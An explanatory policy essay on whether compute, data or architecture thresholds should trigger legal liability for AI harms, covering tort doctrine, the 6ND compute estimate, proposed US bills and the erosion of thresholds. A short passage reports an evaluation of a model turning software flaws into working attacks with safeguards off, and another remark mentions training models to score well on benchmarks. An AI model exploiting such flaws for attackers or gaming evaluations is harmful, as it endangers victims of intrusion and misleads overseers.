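# Compute, data and architecture thresholds in legal liability for AI harms

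## How liability law works, and what compute, data and architecture measure

When an AI system causes damage, a court may have to decide who bears the cost. Most of the rules that courts apply to this question are older than AI and do not depend on how the system was built. In recent years, lawmakers and campaigners have also written rules that apply when a model has a certain technical feature, usually the amount of computation used to train it, but sometimes the kind of data or the model's design. Such a feature is a technical trigger, and the value at which a measurable trigger takes effect is a threshold.

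A threshold of 10^26 operations recurs in American texts, including two 2026 proposals that would have opposite effects on liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which a state senator filed in February as SB 3444, would on certain conditions free developers of models above that threshold from liability for mass-casualty disasters. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (the "ARCH Act"; Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers above the same threshold pay for such disasters however careful they had been. Neither text is law. The Illinois Senate sent its bill back to a committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record, and the ARCH Act is a model bill, a draft that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, offers to state legislatures.

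One number can serve both purposes because it only picks out a group of developers. How the law treats that group is a separate choice, and a threshold of 10^26 does not justify either option. Understanding what would justify one requires some liability law and some arithmetic.

### One accident and several ways to sue

A delivery van's brakes fail on a hill, and the van rolls into a cyclist and breaks her leg. She can sue under tort law, which lets people claim money for harm others have caused them.

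The cyclist's ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law imposes this duty of care on everyone, towards anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. So she can sue a delivery firm she has never dealt with, but she has to show that the firm was careless. If it serviced the brakes on schedule and no competent mechanic would have found the fault, she loses.

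Strict liability takes that defence away. Suppose the same firm stores explosives in a depot on a residential street, and an explosion there breaks her leg. Courts class storing explosives in a populated area as an abnormally dangerous activity, so the firm pays even if it took every precaution. Before putting an activity in this class, courts weigh how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how much social value the activity has and how common it is in the community. Van der Merwe and his co-authors think that developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably qualify. They add that courts hesitate to expand the class, which explains why advocates of strict liability for AI want a legislature to impose it by statute.

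The cyclist might also sue the company that made the brakes under product liability, which makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by their defective products. The defect may lie in one badly made set of brakes, in the design of the whole line, or in a missing warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues call product liability a mixture, though lawyers often describe it as strict. Some of its standards are close to negligence, and the balance differs from state to state. For AI, it is unclear whether a model is a "product" at all. Courts have rarely ruled on software, and so far they have most often said that it is not a product unless it sits inside a physical one. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a companion to the ARCH Act, would settle the question by declaring the most powerful models products and their developers manufacturers.

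The cyclist must prove causation under every one of these headings, even strict liability. The firm may answer that the van had already stopped and she rode into it, or that a thief had cut the brake line. The thief would be what lawyers call an intervening cause, and courts now tend to let that defeat the claim only if the firm could not have foreseen it. Causation also looks like the hardest part of AI cases. In an example from the same article, a criminal uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved, or whose system it was.

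The cyclist has the burden of proof, so she must persuade the court that her account is more likely than not to be true (in American terms, prove it by a "preponderance of the evidence"). But the firm holds the service log. The law has ways of helping her. Under a presumption of negligence, the court would treat the firm as careless unless the firm proved otherwise. An adverse inference would let the court conclude that a missing log would have hurt the firm's case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, argues that AI victims are in a far worse position than the cyclist because a few developers hold the information about design, training and safety choices. It calls the burden of proving fault impossible, but "slow and expensive" would be fairer, since American claimants can obtain a court order for an opponent's documents. The imbalance in access to evidence is still real,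 and it comes up again below.

### Duties before the accident

In the week before the van rolls, an official discovers that the firm has skipped a yearly brake inspection required by a road-safety statute. The state can fine the firm even though nobody has been hurt. The inspection is a regulatory duty, which the firm owes to the state and the state enforces without waiting for an accident. Liability is what the firm owes the cyclist afterwards. The fine does not compensate her for her injured leg, and the firm pays her only if she sues.

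Most of the compute thresholds now in force are regulatory. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws requiring transparency, safety planning and incident reporting from developers of the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

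Statutory duties can affect liability. If the firm broke a statute meant to protect people like the cyclist, a court will often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability. A legislature can change either rule. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that Illinois lawmakers amended Senate Bill 315, which sets duties for large AI developers, to make clear that it created no civil liability. A liability shield, which bars certain claims against a defendant who meets stated conditions, makes compliance sufficient to escape those claims.

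Another reason to want duties as well as lawsuits is that a court can take from a company only what it has. The damages from a disaster that killed thousands could exceed the firm's whole worth, and van der Merwe and his co-authors observe that beyond that point the prospect of being sued gives the firm no further reason to be careful.

### Counting operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a certain way, called the architecture. Training adjusts the parameters as the model processes a lot of data. For a language model, the data come in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

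Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. Because training compute is a count rather than a speed, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that the NVIDIA A100, a widely used chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, would do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed.

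Nobody has to watch the chips to get a decent estimate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) is the usual origin of the shortcut. To process one token, the model passes it forward through the network, which costs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In training, a backward pass follows, which works out how each parameter ought to change and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

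C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed in training, with repeats counted each time. For a model with 10^11 parameters (a hundred billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (fifteen trillion), C is 6ND = 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 48,000 chip-weeks on A100 chips at peak speed. Real training runs reach about 30 to 50% of peak, according to *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. At 40%, ten thousand A100s would need about twelve weeks. The total is just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act and a factor of eleven below the American figure of 10^26. The same model would need about 1.7 × 10^14 tokens to reach 10^26.

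The formula is approximate, and its error can be large for some architectures. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parts, so N should include only the active parameters. If a tenth of our model's parameters were active for any one token, the same total parameter count and the same data would give 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers still use the formula. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it for every experiment because actual compute varies with the implementation, and the formula puts all the experiments on one scale.

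That is good enough for research, but whether it is good enough for a legal threshold depends on who is counting. A developer can look up its own chips and hours, while outsiders often have to guess. Epoch AI attaches 90% intervals to the entries in its database. These extend a factor of three either way for confident estimates, ten for the next grade, and about thirty-one for speculative ones, which include OpenAI's GPT-4. If an outsider's confident estimate for a model is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval runs from about 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, so the model may be on either side of a 10^26 threshold. An injured person might then be unable to tell whether the special rule covers the company she wants to sue. Like the cyclist without the service log, she would lack evidence she needs, but at an earlier step in the case.

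### Which operations count

Pre-training is the large initial run, and fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They recommended counting only pre-training. The EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in its count. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, also favour a broad count by default, covering all computation that directly changes the deployed model's parameters. Companies had changed how they train models between the two papers, and few publish how they now divide their compute.

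In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI notes that with a strong teacher, each operation used to train the student can improve its ability more than ordinary training would. The student's operation count leaves out the operations used to make the teacher.

A training threshold does not count inference, which is the running of a trained model. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2 × N operations per token. For the model above, a thousand-token answer takes around 2 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 45 billion such answers would use as much compute as training. Popular systems can go well past that point, and according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

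Data and architecture are harder than compute to reduce to a single number. The formula includes the volume of data, as D, but not its content, so fifteen trillion tokens of gossip and fifteen trillion tokens of virology give the same C. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, addressed this by setting two thresholds for its reporting duties, 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The European Commission estimates that training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 operations, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Architecture has no natural unit, so legal drafters have to describe it in words. Both of Tsalidis's model bills exclude conventional software that follows only predetermined rules.

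### What a trigger can do

Once a model has the feature in question, the law can attach four kinds of consequence to it.

- It can impose duties. A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts under the EU's AI Act as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider shows otherwise, and the provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Senate Bill 315 in Illinois combines massive computing power with a second condition, annual revenue of more than $500 million, as the Daily Herald reported.
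- It can raise liability, as the ARCH Act would, by replacing negligence with strict liability.
- It can lower liability, as the Illinois shield would.
- It can shift the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute (2024) proposed a presumption of negligence for harm from advanced general-purpose systems above one level of capability, and strict liability above a higher one. Tsalidis's product liability bill would require a developer who blames somebody else's alteration of the model to prove both the alteration and its causal role, and would allow an adverse inference from missing safety records.

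These consequences can combine, and the word "presumption" covers more than one of them. The European presumption concerns whether a model is powerful enough to trigger duties, not whether the provider was careless. The institute's presumption of negligence applies after an injury and directly concerns fault.

Compute can matter in court even when no statute ties liability to it. The law review article raises the possibility that, under existing tort law, a judge deciding whether a harm was foreseeable might treat a very large training run as one reason the developer should have expected a capable, and so potentially dangerous, model. Compute would be only one piece of evidence among several, and the other side could rebut it.

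### Four invented systems

Four imaginary systems make it easier to see where a given rule bites.

- System A is a general-purpose model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by a firm that earns billions.
- System B is a startup's model, distilled from system A with 10^24 FLOP.
- System C designs proteins. Its training took 10^23 FLOP.
- System D is a program of hand-written rules with no training at all.

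Suppose each of them causes an accident that kills either one person or 120 people. The example uses 120 because it exceeds a harm threshold in both proposals. The ARCH Act has a threshold of 100 deaths, and the Illinois bill has one of 100 people killed or seriously injured.

Only system A exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26. System B is a factor of 100 below it, even though it learned from system A. System C is a factor of 1,000 below it, exactly at the former US threshold for biological models. The compute formula can't be applied to system D because there are no quantities to multiply. The harm is the same 120 deaths in each case, and the ordinary duty of reasonable care applies to the makers of all four systems.

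## Whether training compute tracks the danger of a model

Supporters of compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for danger because compute is easier to measure. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP separates system A from the other three hypothetical systems. That threshold is sensible if A is by far the most dangerous of the four, but poor if system B, which learned from A's outputs with a two-hundredth of the compute, can do nearly as much damage.

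Some industries can measure danger more directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can produce such a number for an AI model, and Koessler and colleagues call present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They would rely mainly on capabilities, meaning what a model can do, which developers can test. Compute is a less direct indicator of risk than capability, but a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test.

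Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through three correlations. More compute correlates with lower loss, which is the error in a model's predictions, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend using it because it is easy to calculate in advance, hard to evade and roughly proportional to what the developer spent on the training run.

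### More compute, more capability

Training compute is most firmly linked to a model's loss. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute, parameters and data grow together, a pattern known as scaling laws.

Capability does not always rise smoothly with training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped well above chance. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

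Researchers have reported jumps in capability at different amounts of training compute for different tasks and models, so lawmakers have no single point at which to set a threshold, and the number is largely a matter of judgement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international limits on AI training. Four of them would ban training above a set level, and those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

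The best evidence for the link between compute and capability comes from models that differ in size and little else. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, the largest with about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to their performance and used it to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or slightly better.

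Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this relationship into a formula. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single capability score, and then compared Llama models that shared a training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data:

S = k × ln(C) + b

Here S is the capability score, C is training compute, b is the quality of the recipe, and k measures how much extra compute raises the score. Averaged over three Llama families, k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39, to the score. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 2.65.

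So more compute does buy more capability, provided the recipe stays the same.

### Smaller runs, better models

The recipe has changed. If OpenAI had kept GPT-4's recipe and added only compute, closing the 1.05 gap to GPT-5's score would have taken e^(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times as much compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the larger run would have used about 10^28 FLOP. The three Llama families give different values of k, and even the most favourable one implies about 190 times as much compute.

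Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. The reason was a change in post-training, the stage that follows the large initial run, known as pre-training. Developers had been using about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and these techniques made extra post-training worthwhile. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.

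Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million for pre-training.

Epoch thought the dip in training compute would be temporary. OpenAI had applied the new methods to a smaller model because it was short of time, data and experience, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm that GPT-6 used more compute.

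Even if the largest training runs are growing again, a newer small model can beat an older large one. The compute figures below come from Epoch AI, and the scores come from Ho and colleagues.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.09 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
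| o3-mini | probably below 10^25 | 2.29 |
| o4-mini | probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5 | very likely below GPT-4.5 | 2.65 |

Two models that probably fall below the European threshold of 10^25 outscore the only model in the table whose estimated training compute exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. The comparison somewhat overstates the small models' abilities, because Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where o3-mini and o4-mini are strongest. No single number captures everything a model can do, but a legal compute threshold also relies on a single number, and compute is a worse measure of capability than the benchmark scores.

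Small models also do more computation after training. Reasoning models use extra operations on each answer, which count as inference. The same model can do more when its user gives it longer to think, while its training compute stays the same. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference.

### How fast a fixed threshold wears out

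Better recipes also erode any threshold that stays put. Suppose the compute needed for some fixed level of capability falls by a factor r every year. After t years the requirement has fallen by r^t, so it has fallen tenfold when

t = ln(10) / ln(r)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, that takes about 1.3 years. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2024 would then take 10^25 by early 2026 at the slower rate, or by April 2025 at the faster rate. If lawmakers had set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because of what models trained with that much compute could do, the law would by then exempt new models that could do the same things.

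Even without a teacher model to copy, a startup could eventually match system A with system B's compute, which is 1/200 as much. This would take about 4.8 years if the compute required falls threefold a year, or about 3 years if it falls sixfold a year.

The right value of r is very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from an earlier paper by Ho and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training. The sixfold figure is the central estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper. At fixed compute, b was rising by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. Because k is in the denominator of that exponent, small changes in k have large effects on r, and estimates across the Llama families range from 1, which means no erosion, to 50.

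Other estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

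| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.3 years |
| 3 times (2012–2023, pre-training only) | 2.1 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year |
| 16 times (low end of MIRI's range) | 10 months |
| 60 times (high end of MIRI's range) | 7 months |

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary partly because developers often keep their compute secret, which leaves researchers with few data points. A common method is to pick a level of capability and track the compute needed to reach it over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the compute. Repeating that drop every month for a year would give a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, which Epoch AI rightly dismisses.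 Developers can also train models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the progress.

Epoch's article attributes much of the efficiency gain to better training data, including data that larger models generate, and some of the rest to innovations that help more at larger scale. In one experiment the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds for much larger runs, developers with small budgets gain less from better training methods than the headline rates suggest, and a threshold takes longer to become outdated as models below it improve. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times less than 10^26.

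None of these estimates justifies writing a particular rate into law. The range still matters for drafting because all but the lowest estimates imply that a fixed threshold would be useful for a few years at most, and a bill can take a year or two to pass.

### How many models are above the lines

Better training methods let capable models stay below a compute threshold, but more models cross it as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time for the compute of frontier systems at about six months.

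In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Only two, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch cannot rule out that they reach it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. Its median projection for 2030 is over 200. These figures count each new large training run once and leave out variants that developers build from it, so a law that treats variants as separate models would cover more.

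The largest training runs have probably gone well past 10^26. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 for a leading 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", which is Anthropic's. This is one commentator's guess, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. If it is about right, a model trained with 10^26 now has less than a tenth of the compute of the largest. A threshold set in 2023 to cover only the few most powerful models would now also cover second-tier models, and it would miss newer models that are as capable as those it was meant to cover.

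Outsiders' estimates for GPT-4.5 fall on both sides of the American threshold. The blogger who fitted the Llama curve assumed it used ten times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch lists it at 6.4 × 10^25. For some models with little published detail, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores, and its tests of the method show an average error of a factor of 2.2. This is reasonable for a list of models, but because those entries are derived from benchmark scores, they cannot serve as independent evidence that compute predicts capability.

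### More capability, more harm?

Many useful abilities are also dangerous. OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could turn known software flaws into working attacks, with the safeguards that users normally face turned off. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark and 42.4% on another, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in this field. A security team could use that skill to find out which flaws to repair first, and a criminal could use it to break into bank accounts. The scores are OpenAI's own, and they measure ability under test conditions.

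Heim and Koessler add that people use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so more is at stake when it fails. However, more capable models also tend to make fewer mistakes and resist manipulation better, and Heim and Koessler admit that nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. This is a considerable gap in the argument, because ordinary failures, such as a wrong dose or bad legal advice, could lead to many lawsuits. The case for compute as a proxy is strongest for deliberate misuse and disasters.

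Harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Three months is short, and a poll of the public would miss a rare catastrophe or an attack on a company that its customers never heard about. Still, the result is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a large gain in a model's test scores does not necessarily lead to many more injuries.

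Some dangerous models take very little compute to train. System C, the protein designer, needs only 10^23 FLOP, and its danger would come from what it learned from its data. Heim and Koessler accept that a general compute threshold misses some such models and look to other regulations to cover part of the gap.

### Knowing, hiding and paying for compute

Regardless of how well compute tracks danger, a compute threshold is practical because a developer can know before training starts whether it will cross it, whereas a capability test requires a model to test. A developer planning a run already knows the architecture and the amount of data, and it needs an accurate compute estimate for its own budget.

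Post-training has complicated the count of training compute since 2024, when Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning used around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute in reasoning models could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1%, it would match pre-training compute within eight months, so Epoch did not expect that pace to last much more than a year. A legal count that excludes post-training would now miss a stage that contributes much of a model's capability.

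A compute threshold is harder to evade than a benchmark threshold. If the training recipe stays the same, a developer who uses less compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, but a developer can lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute a developer uses without seeing the model or its data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* looked at three jurisdictions and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

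A developer can also lower its compute count openly through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

Compute also tracks money, so a threshold can spare universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a final training run cost about $70 million at 10^26 FLOP and about $7 million at 10^25. They assumed a low rental price for chips and left out staff and experiments. They also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If training efficiency also triples each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Matching the $70 million model would then cost about $4 million after two years, or about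 $1 million if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

Among the largest developers, a model's training compute can also fail to track its developer's wealth. Epoch cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Most of that money went on things other than the final training run. Under a threshold based on the final run's compute, GPT-5 would have counted as a smaller effort than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had become richer.

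### Sara Hooker's objection

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that policymakers should avoid compute thresholds because compute is a poor proxy for risk, and that such thresholds might soon be obsolete. A US executive order already used one, and the European Union was adopting another. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about what compute thresholds can do and misdescribed the regulations already using them. They granted that the relationship between compute and risk might weaken, but expected any weakening to be gradual.

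Events have supported Hooker's view of how quickly compute thresholds lose their relevance. Reasoning techniques arrived within months, and Epoch roughly estimates that they let a model reach the same capability with a tenth of the pre-training compute, about the reduction that the threefold annual rate produces in two years. By mid-2025 the European threshold, meant for models with unusually powerful capabilities, covered dozens of models, and some small models that probably fell below it outperformed some that it covered.

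Her conclusion that lawmakers should avoid using compute altogether has held up less well. More compute still improves a model when the training method stays the same, as the Llama comparisons show, and a developer with a better method has good reason to use it at a larger scale. Few of the most capable models come from very small training runs that didn't draw on larger ones. President Trump revoked the executive order along with many of his predecessor's other orders, so the revocation is little evidence about the merits of the metric.

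The 2025 paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* finds no consensus in the literature on compute thresholds. Some researchers support them if they are well designed, Hooker would avoid them, and others would accept them only in combination with measures closer to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that thresholds rely on what can be measured, even where the risk itself cannot be fully measured.

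### Updating the number or adjusting the count

One reply to the erosion argument is to update the threshold. The law review article recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide that would let regulators change the threshold quickly.

It is hard to decide whether to raise or lower a compute threshold. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since dangerous models take less compute to train. But Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it. Evaluations may show that models just above the threshold are harmless, and as compute gets cheaper, the threshold covers smaller firms that are less able to bear the burden of compliance. To keep pace with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after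 two years. The lower threshold would cover old, inefficient models such as the original GPT-4 as well as the new ones it was meant for, unless it depended on when each model was trained. A liability statute would also have to specify whether the threshold at the time of training, release or accident applies.

Another reply is to count "effective compute", which multiplies actual training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP using training methods ten times as efficient as those at the reference date would count as 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler think this would be a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

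Adjusting a legal threshold for effective compute would invite litigation. If a model was trained with 10^25 FLOP and a recipe one year newer than the reference, Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 times a year for algorithmic progress puts its effective compute anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Each side could find an honest expert to support its position. Epoch AI also notes that the concept breaks down somewhat for distilled models, because much of their gain comes from a larger model's data. Distillation reproduces an existing level of capability with little compute, but does not take a developer beyond that level. The adjustment therefore works worst for distilled models, for which the raw count is most misleading.

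### Compute as a first filter

The better defence of compute thresholds accepts that compute is a crude proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, Koessler and colleagues, and the law review article all propose using a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and basing any further steps on evaluations and risk assessments. Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the consequences should be.

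Other regulators also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and assesses the risk thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, though a platform does not suddenly become dangerous at that number.

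This answers the complaint about harmless models above the line, but not the one about dangerous models below it. If system A turns out to be safe, its developer has paid for an unnecessary evaluation, and regulators can drop the precautions. System B never gets a closer look that could correct the mistake.

Supporters can argue that a compute threshold still gives early warning, because new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models and can be studied there before they spread. The warning would be short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that frontier capabilities will be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Six months is enough to repair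 some software and warn hospitals, but it is less useful to someone injured in the seventh month by a later model with the same abilities, if her legal claim depends on that model's own training compute.

The filter argument therefore supports using compute thresholds in much of safety regulation, but gives little support for using them in liability law. Heim and Koessler write that tort and criminal law, which apply after the harm, should "of course not hinge on compute thresholds". They do not explain why, but compute is useful to regulators because it can be measured before anyone can test the model. By the time of a lawsuit, the harm has happened and the court can examine the model, the developer's conduct and the chain of events. It has less need of a crude prediction of danger based on training compute.

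A compute threshold does have an advantage over a standard that a judge applies years later, because a developer and its insurer can know before training which rule will apply. This matters because liability also gives developers a reason to take care in advance, and they respond better to a rule they can foresee. But a threshold based on revenue or on the model's intended use could also provide that certainty.

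Errors are also much more serious when a compute threshold determines liability than when it only selects models for evaluation. A filter that wrongly selects a harmless model costs the developer the price of an evaluation. If strict liability applies to a model only because of its compute, the developer may have to pay for a disaster that reasonable care could not have prevented, while the developer of an equally capable model trained with less compute pays only if it was careless. If a liability shield uses the same threshold, an injured person may have no claim against a careless developer because the model was large. Neither rule has a second stage where a better measure of danger could correct the result, unless the legislature adds one.

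## Data volume and data content as triggers

A compute threshold counts the operations used to train a model but ignores what the model learned from. A legislature could instead tie liability to the training data, based on either its volume or its content. Volume adds very little to a compute threshold. Content is more promising because it can identify small models that could do serious harm.

### Volume mostly repeats compute

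Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a model of a given size, twice the data means twice the compute. Developers with bigger budgets usually increase both the model and the data, because scaling laws point to an efficient balance between the two and Heim and Koessler expect developers to aim for it. Suppose every developer used 150 tokens per parameter, like the hundred-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example. Then N = D/150, and the formula becomes

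C = 6 × (D/150) × D = D²/25

On that assumption, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one of 5 × 10^13 (fifty trillion) tokens, so a statute could use either number and cover the same developers.

Real developers use different ratios. To make a model cheap to run, a firm might train only ten billion parameters on fifty trillion tokens. That takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model would reach the volume threshold with 3% of the compute. This would favour a volume threshold if such models were unusually dangerous, but there is little reason to think they are. In a rough ranking of possible metrics, Heim and Koessler rated the amount and quality of training data no higher than compute as an indicator of risk, and harder to measure. These ratings are their own judgement, but nobody seems to have argued the opposite.

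### One trillion tokens or ten?

Volume is also hard to define. If a developer trains a model on the same one trillion tokens ten times, the compute formula counts ten trillion tokens, though most people would say the developer used one trillion. A statute that counted repeats would in effect measure compute, but if it ignored them, the developer could keep training on the same data without getting any closer to the threshold.

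Volume thresholds can also fail when developers train on synthetic data, which a model generates. System B learned from system A's outputs, and Heim and Koessler note that good data can make up for a small quantity. B's developer might need far fewer tokens than a firm training on ordinary web text, so a volume threshold could miss B, as a compute threshold does. Synthetic text is also easy to produce in bulk, so a liability shield that applied only above a certain volume would give developers a reason to pad their data.

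Reinforcement learning hardly has a dataset. If a developer writes 1,000 programming tasks and the model attempts each one 10,000 times, using 5,000 tokens per attempt, the developer could truthfully report the data volume as 1,000 tasks, 10 million attempts or 50 billion tokens.

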